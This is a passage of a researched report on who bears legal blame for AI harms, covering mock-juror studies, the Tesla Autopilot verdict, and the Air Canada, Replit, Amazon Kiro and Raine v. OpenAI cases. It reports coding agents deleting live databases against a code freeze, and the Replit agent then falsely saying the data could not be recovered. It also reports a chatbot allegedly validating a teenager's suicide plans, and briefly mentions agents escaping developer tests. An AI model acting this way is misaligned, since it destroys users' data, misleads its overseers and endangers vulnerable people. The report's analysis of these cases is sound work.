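In the third phase, the mock jurors learned how the law converts their percentages of fault into payments. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares. Under either rule, a court usually deducts the victim's own share first.

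The choice of rule matters most when one defendant has no money. Suppose that the editor who leaked the novel is broke. With the divisions that the three jurors made in the second phase, the author would collect these amounts from the company:

| Fault of author, company and editor | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
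| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

All three jurors saw the facts the same way, yet under proportionate liability, where they assign the AI's 15% of the blame changes the payment by $25,000. Joint and several liability raises every payment and narrows the difference to $15,000. Some difference remains because part of the blame went to the author. Many American states use a compromise in which a defendant can owe the whole amount only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 51%. The company would then pay $90,000 in the first case but only its own share in the other two. A few states still bar victims who are at all at fault from recovering damages, so the author would get nothing there.

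Jurors who knew these consequences could have adjusted their percentages to get the payment they wanted, but few did. After jurors learned of a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 judgements crossed it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American states could safely apply joint and several liability to companies and users that are careless with generative AI, though they accept that this might slow down smaller developers. The European Union has gone further for products released from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them without knowing how a developer and a deployer should share it.

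### Benavides v. Tesla

Real jurors faced a similar question in Miami in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

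McGee was the user, and Tesla was both developer and deployer. According to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*, Tesla blamed driver error rather than the car's design. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

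The first two sums together are Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in total losses, because Florida generally uses proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla. But the punitive damages applied to Tesla alone, so it was ordered to pay about $243 million in total despite having the smaller share of the fault. An investor or a rival carmaker would probably care more about that total than about Tesla's 33% share.

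Earlier research did not clearly predict whom people would blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed the human driver more than the automated car when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. They also cite Valerie Hans's studies of real jurors, which found that they held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but did not simply blame whoever had the most money. In a separate survey, people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more, which is roughly what happened in Miami.

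Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

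A Florida state senator also proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, as 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported. A verdict against a developer can therefore lead politicians to try to protect developers as well as restrain them.

### Polls on who should answer for AI

Polls suggest that the public wants AI companies to be liable, though the wording often favors that answer. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for an advocacy group. Given two opinions, 59% chose the one that people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" by AI "should be able to hold AI developers and/or deployers liable for damages". Another 20% chose the one that Congress "should protect AI companies from liability if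 their AI services cause unintended harm", with the example of helping someone to "build or use a biological or chemical weapon". The rest were unsure.

Few people would want to defend a company in the chemical weapon example, so the 20% may understate support for legal protection. The question also leaves out the user, and its "and/or" wording makes it impossible to tell whether people had developers or deployers in mind.

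YouGov asked people in Britain whom they would blame if a rogue AI breached another company's systems. Between 55% and 58% of each age group put the main blame on the AI company, while 7% of the public blamed the breached company. When asked about prevention, 64% thought companies should be "held legally liable for damage caused by their AI systems". People might well answer differently if a criminal had misused the AI.

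Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) comes closer to comparing the parties. It asked 1,000 American adults, "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" Respondents ranked four parties, and only 12% ranked the platform that carried the content as the most responsible. A platform that hosts a post has less control over it than a deployer has over its own product, so this result is weak evidence of how much people blame deployers.

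### From short stories to a real disaster

Fear after a real disaster might change whom people blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), participants ranked the user, "the developer or deployer" and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms, before and after reading about AI. The 97 people who read warnings about catastrophic risks had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterward, but they ranked the user and the developer or deployer about the same as before. Among the other participants, it made little difference whether the text described AI in human terms. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, by contrast, changing who had chosen the crime moved the user's causality rating by about 30 points. Blame seems to depend more on the account of what happened than on alarm or vocabulary, although reading an article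 is a weak substitute for living through a disaster.

The facts are also much clearer in these experiments than they would be soon after a real disaster. Carro and Lagnado's stories begin with what investigators have confirmed. The FBI did not trace the spores in the anthrax letters until 2007, years after Congress had passed its main laws in response. In the first weeks after an AI disaster, people would react to competing claims from companies, victims and politicians, and none of these experiments tested how people choose among such claims.

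The participants were also unusual. All three research teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Hou and colleagues' sample was young and leaned Democratic. Nguyen and colleagues required a university degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened their survey gave up. Their mock jurors decided alone instead of debating the case as real jurors do. Real juries may also pay more attention to the consequences of their verdicts. Best and Donohue compared verdicts across American states in 2012 and found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with no compensation. Those states may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

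These numbers probably won't carry over to other cases. Henry Brown went shopping while his AI robbed a bank, and participants rated his blame at 36 and the developer's at 82. McGee looked away from the road, and the jury assigned him twice Tesla's share of the blame. The scales aren't comparable, but participants blamed the developer more, while the jury blamed the driver more. The most likely reason is that everyone knows a driver has to watch the road, but people haven't settled how closely someone must supervise an AI agent. If courts or legislators establish such a duty, people may become much readier to blame the user.

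## Air Canada, Replit and Amazon: early mishaps blamed on deployers

In the first well-known court cases about chatbot errors, judges could rely on existing duties without inventing a new one to supervise AI. They ruled against a deployer because businesses must take care over what they tell customers, and against users because lawyers must check what they file. Coding agents arrived later, when the rules were less clear, but the company that ran the agent still took most of the blame.

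### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied within a week. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, a rule set out on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

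An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to a British Columbia tribunal, which hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity theory is Rivers's reading of the airline's argument, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own words. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part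 of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. It argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. The airline also cited its contract terms but didn't submit a copy. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

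The maker of the chatbot's software played no part in the case. Moffatt had dealt only with Air Canada and made a claim only against the airline. The legal question was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care over its own statements, and the answer didn't depend on who had written the software. Air Canada could have tried to blame a supplier, but it didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had used. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. ChatGPT came out nearly three weeks after Moffatt's conversation, so an airline employee or a contractor may well have typed in the bad advice.

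The case is therefore weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests. In a message to a law mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The result was still unsurprising, since an airline would probably have to pay if a human employee gave the same advice.

### The lawyers who cited invented cases

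In another airline case a few months after Moffatt's flight, the blame fell on the users. Roberto Mata was suing Avianca in New York because a metal serving cart had hit his knee, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents that would save the claim, and it generated several that did not exist. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without reading any of them.

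According to *Mata v. Avianca* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York), Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they couldn't find most of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion, the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports.

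Schwartz tried to put some of the blame on the tool. He said he had taken ChatGPT for a "super search engine", and he submitted screenshots of answers stating that the cases were real. Castel noted that the chatbot had made up case law when asked for it. But OpenAI, its developer and deployer, was not a party, and the rule that Castel applied covers people who file papers in court. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, so long as lawyers fulfilled their "gatekeeping role" by ensuring that filings are accurate. He also wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted early what they had done, so the fine punished the cover-up at least as much as the use of ChatGPT.

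Moffatt and Schwartz both believed false answers from chatbots. Moffatt received compensation because a customer may reasonably trust an airline's website, while Schwartz was fined because a lawyer has to check citations. Courts also began writing rules for users around this time. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked its output.

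### Replit's deleted database

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can do harm without anyone believing what it says. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after nine days, including records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then generated a false statement that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin got it back.

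The agent plainly acted against instructions. The incident was also an integration failure, because Replit kept test and live data in one database and let the agent change it. An instruction in a chat window makes an action less likely but doesn't block it, and Lemkin found that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part", which Fortune (2025) put in its headline. The apology with some practical effect came from Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Within 72 hours, Masad had announced several changes:

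- Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.
- It would make it easier to restore an earlier version of an app.
- It would give the agent access to Replit's own documentation, so that it could point users to the restore function.
- It would add a planning mode in which the agent could discuss an app without altering it.

Replit's later documentation describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy, which it cannot use to delete the original. These changes all limit or inform the agent, and none requires retraining the model.

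The model came from another company. Two months before the deletion, Replit (2025) had announced that its agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, made by the developer Anthropic, and it probably still did in July. Masad had credited a previous Claude model with a breakthrough for the entire industry in an earlier interview with Semafor, but SaaStr's account of five things that went wrong doesn't mention Anthropic. Lemkin accepted a little of the blame himself, for assuming that the databases were separate and for believing the agent about the lost data.

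A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, took much more of the blame. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev let the agent update a website from a new laptop. Because of a set-up mistake, the agent couldn't tell the live system from duplicates and erased years of course data. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's support staff and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Claude Code has settings that require approval before it acts, but Grigorev had let it carry out the changes from start to finish. Anthropic was both developer and deployer, yet the blame went to the user because he had controlled the permissions.

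### Amazon's argument over Kiro

In December 2025 a service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, failed after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report based partly on interviews with four people familiar with the matter, made the incident public two months later. Amazon published a rebuttal within about a day.

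| | Financial Times and its sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | A 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs | A "brief" interruption to that one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| What the agent did | Decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran | Statement neither confirms nor denies the deletion |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without a second person's approval | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls |
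| Other incidents | Another Amazon AI tool had disrupted a service earlier | No second event affected AWS |

A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon and employees agree that someone had too much access in the December failure, though their accounts differ in tone. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company gave AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them.

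Amazon and Gizmodo disagree about whether the agent's involvement helps explain the failure. Amazon called it a "coincidence", saying that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. Amazon is comparing the failure with what Kiro would have done under tighter permissions, so it points to the access controls. Gizmodo is comparing it with what an engineer with the same permissions would have done, which makes the decision to delete a live environment the explanation. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but testing that would require error rates for people and agents doing similar work.

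Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer its explanation, because it sells Kiro to other companies. Customers can fix a permissions problem by changing the settings, but poor judgement makes the agent a worse product. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper, for their part, were sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools, which included a target for 80% of its programmers to use them at least weekly.

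A second dispute began in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting.

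Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said an engineer in that case had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it denied a report that junior engineers now needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

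The deleted phrase may have been accurate, since whoever wrote it presumably knew more about the incidents than outsiders do, and Amazon had reasons to want it gone. But the deletion may also have been ordinary editing to remove a mistake. Even the original wording put much of the fault on the deployer, because missing safeguards are an integration failure, so the dispute was over how badly the incidents should reflect on AI.

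### Why the blame stopped at the deployer

Moffatt and Lemkin were customers of the companies they blamed, so they knew whom to complain to, and the companies had a reason to keep them satisfied. To blame Anthropic, Lemkin would have had to explain why it was responsible for what happened to a database it had never seen.

The losses were also small. Air Canada owed about $800, Lemkin recovered his data, and Amazon says no customer asked about its interruption. A deployer can accept responsibility for a small loss at little expense, and an apology with a refund can end the news coverage within a week. Suing a developer would have cost any of these victims far more than they had lost, and the deployers had little reason to sue either.

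Contracts make such suits even harder, because software suppliers commonly disclaim warranties and cap what they owe business customers. A deployer that pays its own customer may therefore recover little from the developer. These terms don't normally bind a victim who never agreed to them, but no victim in these cases tested that.

Above all, the deployers could fix the problem quickly. Air Canada could correct one answer, Replit could separate two databases, and Amazon required a second person's review for access to live systems. Retraining a model to be more careful takes longer and is less certain to work. In Stone's terms, the deployer was the obvious fixer. A company that announces a fix for its own product also more or less accepts that the product was at fault.

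### Crumple zones and many hands

One might suspect that deployers and their staff were blamed because they were convenient targets. Elish (2019) gives a well-known version of this suspicion in *Moral Crumple Zones*, based on several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in EPIC's summary, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. For example, American regulations make airline pilots legally responsible for a flight even while software controls almost everything the plane does (Slate, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, 2016).

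The Kiro case partly fits this pattern. By calling the failure "user error", Amazon directed attention to an engineer rather than to a product it was selling, while it was pressing staff to use such tools. The phrase was also misleading if someone else had given the engineer those broad permissions. But a pilot in Elish's sense takes the blame despite having limited control, and Kiro's user may have had a good deal of control, because Amazon says the agent asks for authorisation unless someone arranges otherwise. Amazon also didn't name the engineer publicly, and it didn't treat the failure as one person's carelessness, since it changed its approval process as well as training staff.

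In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, "the problem of many hands", a phrase she took from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who had used it about public officials. When many people contribute to a system, each may have done too little to seem responsible for the harm, so nobody answers for it. Nissenbaum also warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot came close to that, whereas Amazon defended the computer.

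Many people at Amazon contributed to the Kiro failure: some built the agent, others set the engineer's permissions, managers set targets for AI use, and the engineers went ahead without a second approval. An investigator might struggle to divide the fault among them, but because they all worked for Amazon, a customer could hold the company responsible without knowing which employee did what. In the Replit case the work was spread over separate companies, which should have made the problem worse, but Masad accepted responsibility almost at once. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands seems to become serious only when the contributors belong to different organisations and each has something substantial to lose by coming forward.

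The deployer was often the party best able to prevent the harm, so blaming it is not necessarily scapegoating. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Replit, unlike Anthropic, knew which database was live. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the software engineer Kyler Middleton says that nobody, AI or not, should have had that much access without peer review. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst quoted in the same article, describes AI guardrails as "suggestions rather than hard boundaries", which is a good reason to rely on permissions instead.

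The reply is right about these cases, because Replit, Amazon and Grigorev each gave an agent the power to delete something live and added or recommended safeguards only afterwards. But a developer could reduce the risk for every deployer at once, including careless ones, by training its model to stop before irreversible deletions. Careless deployers seem to be common. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 programmers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey's sponsor sells code-checking software, so it had an interest in the result, though the gap is large.

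### When the losses are large

A large disaster would lack most of what made these mishaps easy to settle. Many victims would be strangers to the deployer, such as patients of a hospital whose supplier ran the agent, and would have no particular reason to blame only the first company they found. If the deployer couldn't pay, the victims' lawyers would look for a richer defendant. Backups and refunds wouldn't undo deaths or a week without electricity. The deployer might also be unable to fix the problem if the agent had found a way around sensible limits, and if agents escaped from a developer's own tests, there might be no separate deployer to blame.

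Large losses also give deployers a reason to sue their suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights. No AI agent was involved, but CrowdStrike was in much the same position as a model's developer, and Delta as its deployer. Passengers sued Delta, as Moffatt had brought a claim against Air Canada. Delta, which put its losses at $500 million, then sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for the slow recovery and said their contract capped its liability. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of Delta's claims go ahead.

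Of the reasons deployers took the blame in these cases, their control over permissions is the most likely to apply in a large disaster too. A power company that let an agent operate its switches with no approval step would find it hard to pass on all the blame for a resulting blackout, however many people lost power.

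## Raine v. OpenAI: a chatbot maker blames its user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents blame OpenAI, which trained the model and ran the chatbot. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says Adam misused ChatGPT.

OpenAI is using "misuse" in a legal sense, to mean that Raine used a product in ways its maker prohibited or could not have foreseen. It doesn't mean that he used AI to harm someone else.

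### The family's case

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his distress. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that the chatbot went on to discuss methods of suicide, validated his plans and discouraged him from letting his family find out. Their causal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hold people's attention, with a memory for personal details, human-like warmth and a strong tendency to agree.
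2. It loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025.
3. It rushed out the model, GPT-4o, to beat a Google event by a day, squeezing months of planned safety tests into a week. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test made up of single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations.
4. Raine came to depend on the chatbot, which kept talking and encouraged him when it should have ended the conversation and sent him to people who could help.

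The second step is weaker than it looks. The family say that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which a boy describing his own despair may not be asking for. The 2024 rules required the chatbot not to "change or quit the conversation", but also to encourage people to seek support, and the 2025 rules still barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the quoted chats are accurate, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's written rules, which undercuts the claim that it was "functioning exactly as designed". That hardly clears OpenAI, since a product that breaks its maker's safety rules may well be defective.

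The last step, that the defect contributed to Raine's death, is the hardest to prove. The family's own complaint quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The family link this rise to the February rule change, but he might have turned to the chatbot more often simply because his condition was getting worse. California law requires the family to show, though not with certainty, that the defect was a substantial factor in his death, and it can be one of several. A victim's existing vulnerability doesn't usually excuse a defendant who made things worse.

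### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal, the company said that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had told the chatbot people were ignoring his cries for help, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Futurism quotes the filing's central sentence, in which OpenAI attributes the harm, "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

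The filing relies partly on OpenAI's terms of use. Gizmodo reports that these required a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from some lawsuits.

OpenAI's claim that Raine's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable" is the weakest part of its answer. The company had written rules for exactly this kind of conversation, and the family say its systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The ban in the terms of use also shows that OpenAI expected some people to do what it banned. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed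 to act".

The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly recognised the danger. In the family's account, as described by Fortune (2025), the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Across thousands of messages, both the family's account and OpenAI's could be true. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI also says that Raine disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. In the final exchange quoted in the complaint, however, he stated his purpose openly. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's excerpts "require more context". It submitted the full transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

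OpenAI has a better argument than its terms of use. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that freed anyone who had been careless earlier from responsibility. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court kept that rule for people who could still control their actions, but not for those in whom a defendant's carelessness had caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The Raines may therefore have to argue about their son's state of mind as well as the chatbot's design.

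### A defect in the model or in the product

Suppose a homework company had built its own chatbot on GPT-4o. The family's allegations would then divide between two companies.

| Alleged defect | Main source | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agreement with the user | Training | Developer |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Training | Developer, though a deployer could limit the length of chats |
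| Memory of intimate details | Product | Deployer |
| No automatic end to a chat after repeated warnings | Product | Deployer |
| Weak age checks and no alerts to parents | Product | Deployer |
| Too little testing before release | Both | Both |

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. In a separate suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleges that the defendants design, develop, test, market and distribute the chatbot. OpenAI's dual role helps the Raines, who don't have to find out which department made the fatal mistake. It also means OpenAI can't blame a careless supplier or business customer, which leaves the user as almost the only other party to blame.

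A legislator still needs the distinction, because the two kinds of defect have different remedies. After the family sued in August 2025, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit their children's use and receive alerts if a teenager seems to be in distress. The family call these controls cosmetic, because parents have to find them and switch them on. A tendency to flatter users is harder to remove, because it comes largely from training. One OpenAI developer has called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it didn't behave as well as it should have.

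A stricter model might not be safer for everyone, because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The clinicians the family cites recommended a middle course, in which the chatbot immediately states that it isn't human and refers the person to someone who can help.

### Where the case stands

In February 2026, a court joined the Raines' suit with 11 others under one judge for pretrial work and trial, and paused the cases until that judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The family had sued months before most of the others and had the most to lose from waiting.

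By 1 December 2026, the group of suits before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Who caused Raine's death was apparently still undecided, as was the more basic question of whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service.

If ChatGPT is a product, California's strict liability rules apply, and its maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. A product is defective under those rules if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would generally have to prove carelessness, and the story of the rushed launch would matter much more.

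### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal judge in Florida had considered the product question in an earlier case. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, took his own life in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) slightly overstates the result. Conway treated the app as a product only for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not for her complaints about the ideas expressed in the chats. Conway also declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations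 are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

Google was closer to a developer whose model another company deploys. The founders of Character Technologies had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and Garcia alleged that their product contained Google's technology. Plaintiffs in related claims also accused Google of knowingly supplying computing infrastructure and investment despite the risks, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Google said that it had not designed or managed the app. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component maker and for aiding and abetting.

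The component theory could apply broadly. The maker of a part is usually liable if the part is defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in building it into a defective product. A developer that only sold access to a sound model would have a good defence, but that defence would be weaker if its engineers had helped a deployer build a companion app.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose, so no jury decided these questions. By then, the suit over the product's design had already led Character.AI to restrict its users by barring under-18s from open-ended conversations. The ruling remains one trial judge's view, which California courts need not follow.

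### When a user harms someone else

OpenAI can more easily blame the user when the user is a murderer. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has since argued that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company either.

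A Kentucky case shows the traditional rule on crimes that come between a careless act and the harm. In 1907 a railway tank car spilled petrol in Louisville and a man struck a match. The state's highest court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if the man had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to light the petrol, because the railway did not have to anticipate arson.

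Courts now put more weight on whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves the street door unlocked after a string of robberies can be liable for the next robbery, because the lock was there to keep robbers out. The landlord has a much better defence if an intruder pulls off a neglected, loose stair rail and uses it as a club, because the danger of a loose rail is that people may fall.

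In the Florida shooting, the result of this test depends on how specifically one describes the crime. OpenAI may well have been unable to foresee this gunman's attack, but it could certainly foresee that some users would want help with violence, since it trains its models to refuse such requests. Foreseeing that general risk may be enough for a claim that the product was badly designed. A claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody requires a more specific risk, because a warning has to be about a particular person.

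Courts are also reluctant to make anyone responsible for warning about other people's crimes. California's Supreme Court made a well-known exception in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. A Florida appeals court refused to follow it in 1991. Even where the exception exists, it would apply to a chatbot company only if a court accepted that the company resembles a therapist.

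Other suits allege that OpenAI knew much more. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families sued OpenAI after a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for not telling the authorities about the attacker, whose account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) counts thirty more complaints in September. In a third case, a woman alleges that she warned OpenAI about the user who was stalking her, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but left his account unrestricted, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her case for foreseeability looks the strongest of the three, and the Florida widow's looks the weakest.

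Causation is still hard to prove even where OpenAI had a warning. The families have to show that a report would have led the police to act in time, and that ChatGPT gave the attacker something he would otherwise have lacked. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that such claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case, which seems right.

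A broad duty to report would have serious drawbacks. OpenAI claimed about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a million were planning an attack, that would be 700 people. A filter that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent user in a thousand would produce about 700,000 false reports. Human review could greatly reduce that number, as it presumably does already, but reviewers would have to read many private conversations. A narrower duty that applies only once staff have identified a credible threat would avoid most of these problems, though it would give companies some reason not to look for threats.

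### The suits by eight states

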